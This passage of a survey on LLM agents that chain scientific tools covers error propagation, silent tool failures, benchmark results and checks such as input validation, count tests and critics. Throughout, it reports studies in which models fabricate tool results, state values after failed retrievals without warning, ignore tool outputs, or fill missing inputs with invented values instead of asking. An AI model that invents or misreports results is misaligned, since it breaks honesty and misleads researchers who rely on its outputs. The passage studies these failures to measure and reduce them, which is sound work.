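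Scores for newer models come mainly from related tests. One is *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others. The test has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers, according to a secondary source, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026). The same source reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.3% in Anthropic's own test in June 2026. Google reported 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the two scores aren't comparable because each company used its own setup.

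*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports weaker results across 121 servers and 24 models. Even the strongest agents completed only about half of the tasks, and every model failed on the same third, roughly. Accuracy fell as chains got longer. Longer chains have more dependencies between steps, but also more chances to choose a wrong tool or enter a bad input, and a whole-task score can't separate these causes.

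## Passing results between tools and recovering from errors

An agent that calls the right tools in the right order still gets a wrong answer if it passes the wrong value from one tool to the next. In the crystal chain, the agent has to copy a SMILES string from one result into the next call, then do the same with a CAS number. An error in either copy could produce the price of a different substance.

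### How a result becomes an input

In a ReAct loop, the model passes results between tools. Each result arrives as text in the model's context, and the model copies the part it needs into its next call. This works for short values such as a temperature or an identifier, but a model can't reliably copy a matrix with a million entries.

SciAgentGym, the environment that holds Shen and colleagues' 1,780 scientific tools, restricts what the tools can exchange. Every input has to be a number, a piece of text, a true-or-false value, or a collection of these. For example, a tool that works on a molecule rebuilds it from a SMILES string. If a result is too large to write out, the tool saves it to a file and returns the file's location with a short summary. Agents that write code, such as Biomni, can also store a result in a variable and pass it on without copying it.

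In one of the published runs, Claude Sonnet 4 solves an optics problem. It has to find which visible wavelengths are strengthened when white light reflects off a film that is 350 nm thick and has a refractive index of 1.4.

1. Claude called an interference calculator, which failed with an error about a data type.
2. It tried a second tool, which returned 391.85 nm and 653.33 nm.
3. It passed each wavelength to a third tool, which calculated how far the light waves shift against each other.
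4. It asked a fourth tool for a spectrum and wrote the range as text, "380" to "750". The tool rejected this. Claude changed the values to "380nm" and "750nm", and the tool rejected those too.

The final answer was correct, although three of the six calls had failed. Claude got past the first error by switching tools, but it seems to have misread the second. The tool probably required plain numbers, which the expert's solution uses for the same range, but Claude added a unit, which took the input further from that format.

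Claude also had to make up two inputs. The question specifies only that the materials on either side of the film have a higher refractive index, so Claude entered 1.5 and 1.6. These choices didn't affect the answer, which depends on which index is higher and not on the exact values. In the crystal chain, however, an invented temperature or pressure changes the result.

### Errors that stop a run and errors that don't

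Five errors are common when an agent passes values between tools:

| Error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier | Looking up the CAS number of a similar substance | The tool returns a valid result for the wrong thing |
| Wrong unit or format | Entering a pressure in bar where the tool expects pascals | A wrong format often stops the run, but a wrong unit rarely does |
| Missing parameter | Requesting an adsorption simulation without a pressure | The run stops, unless the tool or the model fills in a value |
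| Ignored result | Looking up a price, then stating a different one from memory | The run continues |
| Invented result | Stating a price without running the lookup | The run continues |

An error that stops the run is visible, so the agent or the user can respond to it. Behaviour meant to be helpful can turn a visible error into a silent one. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), describes a test in which users left out information that a tool required. The models tended to fill the gap with a plausible value instead of asking for the real one, so calls that would have failed ran with values the user had not supplied.

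### How errors add up

Errors compound over a chain as misses do in a search. If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.95, independently of the others, the success rate of an eight-step chain is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so about a third of the chains fail even though each step looks reliable. For 95% of eight-step chains to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.4% of the time.

If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the success rate of a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Repairing half the errors would raise the success rate of each step from 95% to 97.5%, and that of the chain from 66% to 82%. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, so silent errors do as much damage as before.

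Errors in real runs tend to cluster, as search misses do, so fully correct runs are somewhat more common than this. But *p* may fall as a run gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which programming agents reread files and repeated failed calls more often as the conversation grew.

### SciAgentBench

Shen and colleagues' benchmark, SciAgentBench, measures how success changes with the length of a task. It has 259 tasks with 1,134 sub-questions and uses the tools in SciAgentGym. There are 109 tasks in physics, 81 in chemistry, 37 in materials science and 32 in the life sciences. About 65% of the tasks include images, such as spectra or phase diagrams.

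The number of steps sets the difficulty. There are 54 short tasks with up to three steps, 126 medium tasks with four to seven, and 79 long tasks with eight or more. An agent can make up to 50 rounds of tool calls, and it succeeds only if it answers every sub-question correctly. These are the success rates of six of the 19 models, with the average for all 19:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
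|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4% | 40.3% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 32.6% | 54.2% | 33.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4% | 23.4% | 44.4% | 25.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 18.7% | 36.0% | 17.4% | 9.2% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.3% | 28.3% | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

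(The last three columns are with tools.)

GPT-5's success rate falls on longer tasks, but by less than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failure. Suppose every short task had exactly three steps and every long one exactly eight, which gives the smallest decline the categories allow. GPT-5's 58.8% success rate on short tasks would then imply about 84% per step and 24% on long tasks, but it achieved 34.6% on the long tasks. The same calculation gives 23% for Claude Sonnet 4, close to its actual 20.3%. GPT-5 may have been better at repairing its errors, though the long tasks also differ from the short ones in other ways.

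The overall scores look low partly because a model must answer every sub-question correctly to pass a task. Tasks have 4.4 sub-questions on average, so a model that got 82% of sub-questions right, independently of one another, would pass only about 41% of tasks.

Shen and colleagues also gave about 5,000 candidate tasks to four leading models without tools and discarded every task on which the models' average accuracy exceeded 50%. The success rates therefore don't apply to scientific problems in general. The filter probably exaggerates the benefit of tools too, because it selected tasks that models had trouble solving without them. GPT-5 was one of the four models used for filtering and was then tested on the remaining tasks.

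SciAgentBench gave each agent only the tools relevant to its task, which in the published examples means four or five of the 1,780. The size of the full collection therefore has little effect on the scores, which measure how well a model uses tools already selected for it. Finding the right tools in a large registry would add further errors.

The grading is also imperfect. In one published example, the task is to find the maximum load a truss can carry, first with the force in its original direction and then with it reversed. The reference answers are 189.6 kN and 68.9 kN. A trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.90 kN and 194.89 kN, apparently swapping the two directions, and the grader marked this as correct. An engineer who relied on the second figure could load the truss to nearly three times its limit under the reversed force.

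All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and SciAgentBench appears to have no published scores for newer ones. Results from another benchmark suggest newer models would do much better. Terminal-Bench tested agents on 70 tasks from researchers' own work, and the best, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0%. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard for the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra has since reached 68.1%. The two benchmarks are too different to convert scores between them, but GPT-5's 41.3% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

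### What agents do after an error message

Shen and colleagues also examined 6,617 errors from their test to see what the models did next. They calculated four measures for each model:

| Measure | Meaning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After an error, the model's next action is different | 32.9% |
| Tuning | When the model calls the same tool with changed inputs, the call succeeds | 6.6% |
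| Switching | When the model changes to another tool or approach, it succeeds | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | After an error, the model avoids making the identical call and failing again | 35.7% |

The typical model repeated exactly the same action after about two in three errors, and when it did change something, the change seldom worked. The tuning and switching scores cover only the cases in which the model changed something, so a model with the median scores would fix 2% to 5% of all errors with its next action (0.329 × 0.066 and 0.329 × 0.153).

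Loop escape is almost the same measure as adaptation. The two differ only when an identical call succeeds on the second try. Shen and colleagues describe the four low scores as a chain of failures, but these two scores largely measure the same failure.

Stronger models recovered from errors more often. Claude Sonnet 4 followed an error with a correct action 40% of the time at steps 2 and 3, 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. Shen and colleagues interpret Claude's results as a sign that strong models go through a difficult phase and then escape it. The swings could also be due to chance if few errors occurred at each stage.

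GPT-5 made an average of 3.41 tool calls per task, while Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.55 and succeeded far less often. Much of the difference comes from repetition. In one mechanics problem, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the largest twisting force that a steel rod and an aluminum tube could bear together. It calculated the stress in each for a trial force, then repeated the same two calculations until it reached the limit of 50 rounds. It never changed the force or compared the stresses with the permitted values. None of these calls failed, so an analysis that starts from error messages would miss the loop.

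Making few calls doesn't always mean a model is efficient, though. The tasks need at least 4.6 steps on average, based on the lower limit of each difficulty category, but GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls, so it must have worked out some steps in its own text. Working without tools is fine for simple arithmetic but risky when the answer depends on a database or a simulation. Across all the models, making more calls was only weakly correlated with less success (−0.18).

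Practice in recovering from errors seems to help. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.1% after training with SciForge's recovery examples and 26.6% without them, a difference of about nine tasks. With the examples, its chemistry score rose from 26.4% to 35.2%, but its materials science score fell from 14.7% to 9.1%. The corrected call in these examples always goes to the same tool as the failed call, so the model is trained on only one kind of repair.

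Recovering from errors remains a weakness in newer agents. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up-to-date models in Claude Code and Codex on realistic scientific workflows, and lists the agents' limited ability to correct themselves among the three main reasons for failure.

### When the tool doesn't report a failure

All 6,617 errors came with a signal that something had gone wrong. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what happens without such a signal. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional computer systems, such as a bank or a stock warehouse. The model had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it reported success.

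A response counted as dishonest if the model stated a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or gave a false reason for not answering. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ordinary instruction to base its answer on the tool's output:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
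| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model's responses were honest whenever the tool reported a failure. The other rates are less alarming than they look, because responses that repeated an unreadable value such as "#Zx!!" as the answer also counted as dishonest. A person would notice such a value at once, though another tool later in the chain might not detect it. Outdated data is a greater danger in research because an old value looks just like a current one.

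A short added instruction required the model to state, on a line before its answer, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% on the 688 questions in the main analysis. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the experiment did not test whether the instruction also makes a model reject good results.

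*When Tools Fail* (2026) includes tool outputs that a language model has corrupted without adding an error message. The corruption was meant to be obvious to a careful reader, but in one set of results, GLM-5.1, the strongest of the five models, completed only 37% of the tasks, or 42% with a hint.

### Silent errors in scientific tools

Scientific databases can leave out information without any sign of failure. For example, a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as if they were all the records. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for such cases in ToolUniverse.

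Researchers used language models to find possible problems in the documentation of biological databases and to test those problems with an agent. Two of the researchers then checked the results for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. The team had selected databases whose documentation already pointed to possible problems, so these figures do not estimate how often tools fail silently.

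Most of the failures arose before the agent saw any data. Singh and colleagues traced 52 to the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects each database to ToolUniverse. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells, but its programming interface omits both figures. BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, returns the identifiers that other databases use for a genome, but the wrapper keeps only BV-BRC's internal ones, so the agent has no identifier it can use to look up the genome elsewhere.

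The agent was responsible for a few of the failures. ChIP-Atlas, which records where proteins bind to DNA, scores each binding site as −10 log₁₀(*q*), where *q* measures how likely the site is to be a false positive. A score of 50 means *q* = 0.00001. The agent got the right score from the right tool but misread it as a general confidence rating.

The agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete. It ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and a stronger one might give such warnings more often. But no model can report a missing field without some sign that the field exists, so most of these failures would need a fix in the tools.

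Silent errors also arise when an agent applies a standard method to unsuitable data. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology*, a company blog post, describes a test in which the expected correlation was about 0.308. GPT-5.5 returned −0.157 in all three runs. It had scaled the gene counts of every cell to the same total, which is normal for data covering all genes, but this dataset covered only 374. A few genes made up much of each cell's total, so after scaling, a rise in one gene's share forced the others' shares down. Two Claude models made the same mistake. The older GPT-5.4 avoided it in two of three runs.

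The code ran without errors and the number was a possible correlation, but its sign was wrong. All three of GPT-5.5's runs agreed, so repeating the analysis would only have increased a researcher's confidence in the wrong result. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) found the same problem in astrophysics, where an agent working without enough context mostly failed by computing wrong results without raising an error, and never pointed out known problems in its own results. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a gravitational-wave benchmark, distinguishes coding errors, which can leave the agent with no result, from errors of method, which leave a plausible but wrong one.

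### Skipped tools, ignored results and inventions

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates several of these errors with 1,000 tasks. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. For example, if the tool returns a made-up share price and the model answers with the price from its training data, this shows that the model did not use the tool's result. The other 250 tasks need no tool. A set of rules and two model judges classify each response by majority vote.

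The table shows six of the 19 models, with percentages for the tasks that need a tool:

| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
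| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use, though its lead over the next model is within the margin of error. In nearly every model, most failures came from skipping the tool. Once Grok had called a tool, it used the result properly 97.9% of the time. At that rate, it would use every result properly in only 84% of eight-call sequences.

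By the rule-based count, and excluding the two Llama 3.1 models, the median rate at which models ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests this may be because models have strong expectations about figures such as share prices. In science, models might also ignore results that involve well-known physical constants or the properties of common compounds.

The low figures for invented data count only inventions that followed a real tool call, so they miss some fabricated results. If a model makes up its output without calling a tool, the case is counted as "skipped the tool" instead. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a proper tool call, but in several cases they named a tool as the source of plausible-looking values.

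The test's five fields are finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, so it mostly covers professional work rather than science. Each task is a single question that doesn't involve chaining tools or recovering from an earlier mistake.

### Following one wrong value through a run

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, first released April 2026, since reanalyzed) measured how a single wrong input affects the final answer. The tools simulated calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Most always return the same output for the same input, so a program could work out the correct result and check the agent's calls, inputs and answer against it.

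Each model did the same task twice. In one run, a program intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one input with a wrong but valid value, for example by changing London to Manchester or substituting another patient's number. The tool then ran as usual, and the agent received the result. The effect of the change is the difference between the two error rates:

effect = *P*(wrong answer | altered input) − *P*(wrong answer | original input)

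Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% with the original input to 74.5% with the altered input, an increase of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). This average includes many runs in which the altered input could not cause an error because the agent never executed a tool. In the 376 pairs where the agent ran at least one tool and every call was valid, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In this group, the agents solved 277 tasks with the original input but got 186 of them (67%) wrong with the altered input.

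The agents rarely noticed the problem. In 157 of the 286 pairs where a right answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct input. Checking whether a result concerns the right subject, such as the city or patient in the question, is better than simply distrusting surprising values, which ToolFailBench counts as an error.

A panel of three model judges put the increase at only 2.5 points for the same runs. The judges compared each answer with a task description that didn't contain the correct value, so they often couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate of the propagation probability, about 0.62, after finding that its method didn't measure propagation.

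The study covers models from 2025 or earlier, and its prompt made the task harder by not explaining which inputs each tool accepts. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on unaltered runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The 44.7-point increase in valid runs is the most relevant figure for scientific chains, but it comes from short everyday tasks. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a simulation workflow.

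Gurram also counted how often 13 models reported a tool's result without running any tool. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for the small open model Hermes 3. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge identified. In a separate trial with four OpenAI models, the overall rate was similar with simulated tools (13.8%) and real ones (11.6%).

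Much of this invention of results came from the software around the models. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the reported result was the model's guess at what the tool would return. ChemCrow avoids this by pausing text generation after each tool request until the real result arrives. The interface can also change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's setup and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

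## Checking a choice before, during and after the run

Agents often miss their own mistakes, so developers surround them with checks. Some take place before an agent ever sees a tool, some before or after each call, and some once the agent has an answer. Each catches different errors:

| Check | When | Can catch | Can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | Before a tool joins the registry | A tool that crashes or doesn't match its description | A good tool used for the wrong question |
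| Input validation | Before a call | An invented tool, a missing input, text in place of a number | A wrong value of the right type |
| Error message | After a call | A call that failed visibly | A wrong result from a call that ran |
| Scientific check | After a call | A result that breaks a known rule | An error that no rule covers |
| Second tool | After a call | Two sources that disagree | An error that both sources share |
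| Critic | On the plan or the final answer | A skipped step or an unanswered part of the question | A plausible wrong number |
| Human review | At any stage | An unsuitable method | An error buried in a very long record |

### Admitting a tool to the registry

ToolUniverse's developers describe a four-step process for admitting tools:

1. Programs generate sample inputs, including unusual ones, run the tool on them and compare its behavior with its description.
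2. Human experts review the tool.
3. The team admits the tool or returns it for revision and another review.
4. After admission, the team monitors the tool and fixes bugs that users report.

The expert review in step 2 depends on where the tool comes from:

| Origin of the tool | What the reviewers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Official data source | The tool returns the same records as the source | Drug data from the US Food and Drug Administration |
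| Peer-reviewed method | The tool reproduces the published behavior on reference inputs | Boltz-2, which predicts how molecules bind |
| Service run by its original developers | The connection works, as confirmed with those developers | ESM Cambrian, a protein language model |
| Anything else | The outputs are scientifically correct and make sense | ToolUniverse's own enzyme calculators |

Only the last kind of review examines the science in full. Most of the registry's tools query databases, so they presumably get the first kind, which takes the source's data as given. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but Singh and colleagues found many silent failures in tools that were already in the registry. For example, the website of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, shows which organism the model iRC1080 describes, but the database's programming interface leaves that field empty.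 A tool that passes on the empty field matches its source, so a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

Comparing a tool with a publication has a similar weakness, because the publication may be wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a simulation program from a published model. The publication describing the model had left out a term for the annihilation of defects, and the agent left it out too. Finding the omission took extensive testing and human reviewers deliberately looking for faults, because automated checks alone didn't reveal it.

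Admission tests also evaluate each tool separately. A model that predicts heat stability and one that predicts stability to solvent removal could both pass, and the agent could still pick the wrong one for the crystal question.

### Checking inputs before a call

If an agent calls ToolUniverse's ChEMBL similarity search without a `query`, it gets a message that the input is required. A similarity threshold of "high" would also fail, because the threshold must be a whole number.

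Stricter validation also rejects input names that the tool doesn't recognize, which matters because many scientific databases ignore such inputs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but misnamed filters to 15 public research databases and services. Ten of them ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered search without a warning. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. One such mistake is to send `organism=human` to NCBI, which expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text.

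Checking filter names against the service's published list prevents many wrong answers. In a test on nine real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation in which one filter name was wrong. The check reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. But it can't detect a misspelled value under a correct name, and three services ignored a filter without warning when its value contained a typo, such as an invalid year.

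Units need a different check. Suppose the adsorption simulator expects pascals and the agent enters 1, meaning 1 bar. The number has the right type but is too low by a factor of 100,000. A minimum allowed pressure would catch this mistake, but only if the tool's description included one.

### Fixing the method inside the tool

Input validation does little to ensure a sound method if the agent writes the analysis itself. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, propose that the model should only choose a tool and its inputs, and that a fixed program should do the scientific computation. If *D* is the data, *x* the inputs that the model chooses and *T* the program, the result is

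*R* = *T*(*D*, *x*)

The program has no random element, so the same data and inputs always give the same result, whichever model made the call. This approach is called deterministic mediation.

The developers tested it on photoluminescence, the light that a material emits after a light source excites it. The analysis measures how the light's intensity *I* grows with the excitation power *P* by fitting the curve *I* = *aP*ᵇ. The developers asked a doctoral student 30 questions about how she does this and built her method into a tool. Seven of her answers contradicted their first version. For instance, they had assumed the wrong mathematical shape for the peaks and had measured a peak's area where she reads its maximum height. She had refined these details over four years, and no one had written them down.

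They then gave the same data file and the same request to their own system and three commercial ones, four times each:

| System | Valid results | Exponent *b* | Variation in measured intensity | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | Under 0.01% | 0:34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 54.8% | 4:21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 30.1% | 5:15 |
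| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | About 0.24 | Not applicable | 1:50 |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs. It found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background in different ways. Gemini skipped a necessary unit conversion in every run. Claude fitted the wrong peak in most runs, but its exponents looked excellent, so a researcher who compared only the exponents would not have noticed the error.

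The comparison favors the fixed tool because it contained the student's method, while the commercial systems received a plain request that didn't explain the method. A fairer test would give them the written procedure, or have them save their code and rerun it. The test also covers only one dataset, and Adamidis and colleagues don't claim that code-writing agents can never be reproducible.

A reproducible result can still be wrong. The first version of the tool used the wrong peak shape and would also have given the same answer every time. The final version's exponent came within 0.02 of the student's manual result, which is better evidence of correctness than reproducibility. Keeping the method fixed makes most sense for an established analysis that a laboratory repeats often, such as the adsorption simulation in the crystal chain. It is less useful when the researcher is still deciding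 which method to use.

### Testing the result after a call

The simplest check after a call is to look for an error message, but models often respond badly to these messages, and silent errors don't produce them. A program can catch some silent errors by testing whether the result obeys a rule that must hold. In the crystal chain, it could compare the chemical elements before and after the conversion to SMILES. A missing metal would show that the converter had kept only the organic part.

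Dip and colleagues use a rule for counts. Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many of its samples are human and come from the liver. That number, plus the number of human samples that don't come from the liver, must equal the number of all human samples. If *N* is the count that the catalog returns, *F* the earlier conditions and *C* the last one, then

*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*)

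If the catalog has 60 human samples and ignores the tissue filter, all three searches return 60, even though two of the counts should add up to the third. SilentGuard runs the two extra searches itself and repeats the test for every condition, so it can detect a wrong count without having the correct one.

The experiment also compared different ways of using the test. Seven open-weight models answered counting questions from a catalog that had been rigged to return wrong counts:

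| Response to a count that fails the test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count from the agent | 1.7% |

A warning alone was almost useless. Agents often mentioned it and expressed less confidence, but still gave the wrong number. When agents were allowed to give no number, wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for every model, including three versions of GPT-5.6 in a later test, where wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

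However, a model judge needs evidence as well as the power to block results. When a judge could block results but had no access to the extra searches, 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

The 1.7% figure applies to the kinds of fault that the count test was designed to detect. On new kinds of fault, withholding results reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. SilentGuard also avoids wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, so the researcher still has to find the missing counts another way. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

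### Ready-made scientific checks

Physical laws provide rules for simulations. Suppose a program claims that *u* solves the equation *Lu* = *f*, where *L* stands for the operations that the equation applies to *u*. A check can calculate how far the two sides differ:

*r* = ‖*Lu* − *f*‖ / (‖*Lu*‖ + ‖*f*‖ + 10⁻¹²)

The value is 0 for an exact solution and close to 1 for a very bad one. (The tiny constant only prevents division by zero.)

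In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents repair scientific programs better when such checks come ready to run. The agents used DeepSeek Flash and mostly started from programs that had failed SciCode, a benchmark of research programming. In the main comparison, two groups of agents received the same written rules, test inputs and tolerances, and both could run Python. One group also received a working checker, while the other had to write any checker it used.

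| Tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 SciCode tasks not used to develop earlier checks | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| 12 other SciCode tasks | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 SciCode tasks used to develop the checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 differential-equation tasks | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

This is weak evidence that the checks help. Of the 15 tasks in the first row, the checks did better on three, the written rules did better on one, and the two tied on 11. If the checks made no difference, four untied tasks would still split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. The third row shows a larger gain, but the developers had worked with those tasks when they built the checks.

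It's also unclear whether the checks caused the gains. In two of the three tasks where results were better with the checks, the checks had found no fault in the starting program. One of these programs was a broken molecular simulation that passed all five of its checks. Both agents that repaired it found the remaining faults with their own Python code.

The checks flagged only three of the 15 broken starting programs. For seven of those tasks, Ning and colleagues also tested the checks on faults they planted. The checks caught all seven planted faults but flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault. People who write a check can easily plant the kind of error it looks for, so a good score on planted errors is weak evidence that the check will catch real ones.

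Simple limits on acceptable values would catch some serious errors. In *Plausible but Wrong*, an astrophysics agent reported physically impossible estimates as valid results. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes RADAR, a data-analysis system that checks the inputs and results of each operation against a record of what the agent has found in the data. In tests that removed parts of the system, these checks contributed to higher scores and fewer silent errors.

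### The oxytocin receptor: a valid call to the wrong source

One ToolUniverse case study shows a choice that needs more than format checks. A user asked whether the oxytocin receptor is a suitable drug target, and whether the known drugs that act on it offer a starting point for treating autism. The hypothesis behind the question is that activating the receptor makes people more sociable.

The agent first requested the protein's structure from AlphaFold, which predicts structures from sequences. It received a model of all 389 amino acids with an average confidence of 78.6 out of 100. An agent could easily have stopped there, because the tool existed, the identifier was correct and the result was in the right format. The average confidence was also above 70, the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

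The agent then searched a database of experimental structures and found three:

| Structure | State of the receptor | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 7RYC | Active, bound to oxytocin | 2.9 Å |
| 7QVM | Active | 3.25 Å |
| 6TPK | Inactive | 3.2 Å |

(Resolution is in ångströms, and a lower number means finer detail.)

This receptor changes shape when it becomes active, and a drug designed for one shape may not fit the other. Since the hypothesis calls for activating the receptor, Gao and colleagues judge that the design should be based on the active structures. The AlphaFold model is a poorer choice because design depends on the receptor's shape in a particular state with a molecule bound to it.

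A rule such as "prefer experiments to predictions" would not be enough to pick the right structure, because it would also accept the inactive one. Ranking by resolution would put the inactive structure ahead of one of the active ones. The right structure depends on what the drug is supposed to do, and that information isn't in any of the structure files. If the user had wanted to block the receptor, as the drug atosiban does to delay labor, the inactive structure would probably have been the better choice.

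In the same case, a prediction tool gave the experimental drug nolasiban a score of 0.93 for its ability to enter the brain. The score made nolasiban look like a promising candidate for autism, but the drug blocks the receptor. The agent noticed the conflict because it had also looked up how the drugs work. Comparing results from different tools can therefore reveal an unsuitable choice, if the agent knows which comparison matters. The developers chose this case to demonstrate their system, so it doesn't show how often agents make such comparisons on their own.

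### Critics that send the work back

A critic is a language model that reviews an agent's plan or answer and can send it back with suggestions. Panigrahi and colleagues added one to Biomni and tested it on HeurekaBench's 50 open questions, with scores from 1 to 5. The critic reviewed either the first plan or the finished analysis. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Model running Biomni | No critic | Critic on the plan | Critic at the end |
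|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 ± 0.05 | 1.92 ± 0.10 | 2.40 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 ± 0.03 | 1.56 ± 0.08 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |

According to the abstract, a critic can improve "ill-formed responses" from open models by up to 22%. That figure matches the rise in GPT-OSS's average score over all 50 questions in a single run, from 2.04 to 2.49. Over three runs, the gain was about 15%, which still brought GPT-OSS close to Claude Sonnet 4's score of 2.58 without a critic. But the same kind of critic made Qwen slightly worse.

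Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that a critic at the end of the run mainly helps with poor answers. With GPT-OSS, the average score on the 30 lowest-scoring questions rose from 1.32 to 1.91. Part of this rise would probably have happened without a critic, because answers that score very badly in one run tend to score better in the next by chance. Qwen's results fit this explanation well. Its lowest-scoring answers improved, its highest-scoring ones got worse, and its overall average fell.

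Criticizing the plan lowered the average score for both models. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, however, scores rose when Gemini 3 Pro criticized other models' plans. The quality of the critic may explain the difference, although the two tests also used different tasks and agents. Before an analysis starts, a critic has no results to judge the plan by, so a weak critic may well replace a good plan with a worse one.

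A critic at the end of a run can notice that an analysis never compared young and old muscle, because the omission shows in the text, but it is much less likely to notice a plausible wrong number. The model judge that Dip and colleagues tested also struggled to spot wrong counts until it could see the extra searches. A critic would probably be more useful if it could run its own checks. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that scientific agents correct themselves by testing whether their results are plausible and consistent with the evidence.

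### Records of what the agent did

To check an agent's work afterwards, a researcher needs a provenance record, which shows where each result came from. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) describes a system that stores every action with its inputs, settings, software environment, output and time, and treats any unrecorded action as if it had never happened. The system also keeps failed actions, so a researcher can see, for example, that the agent tried three simulations and used only the last.

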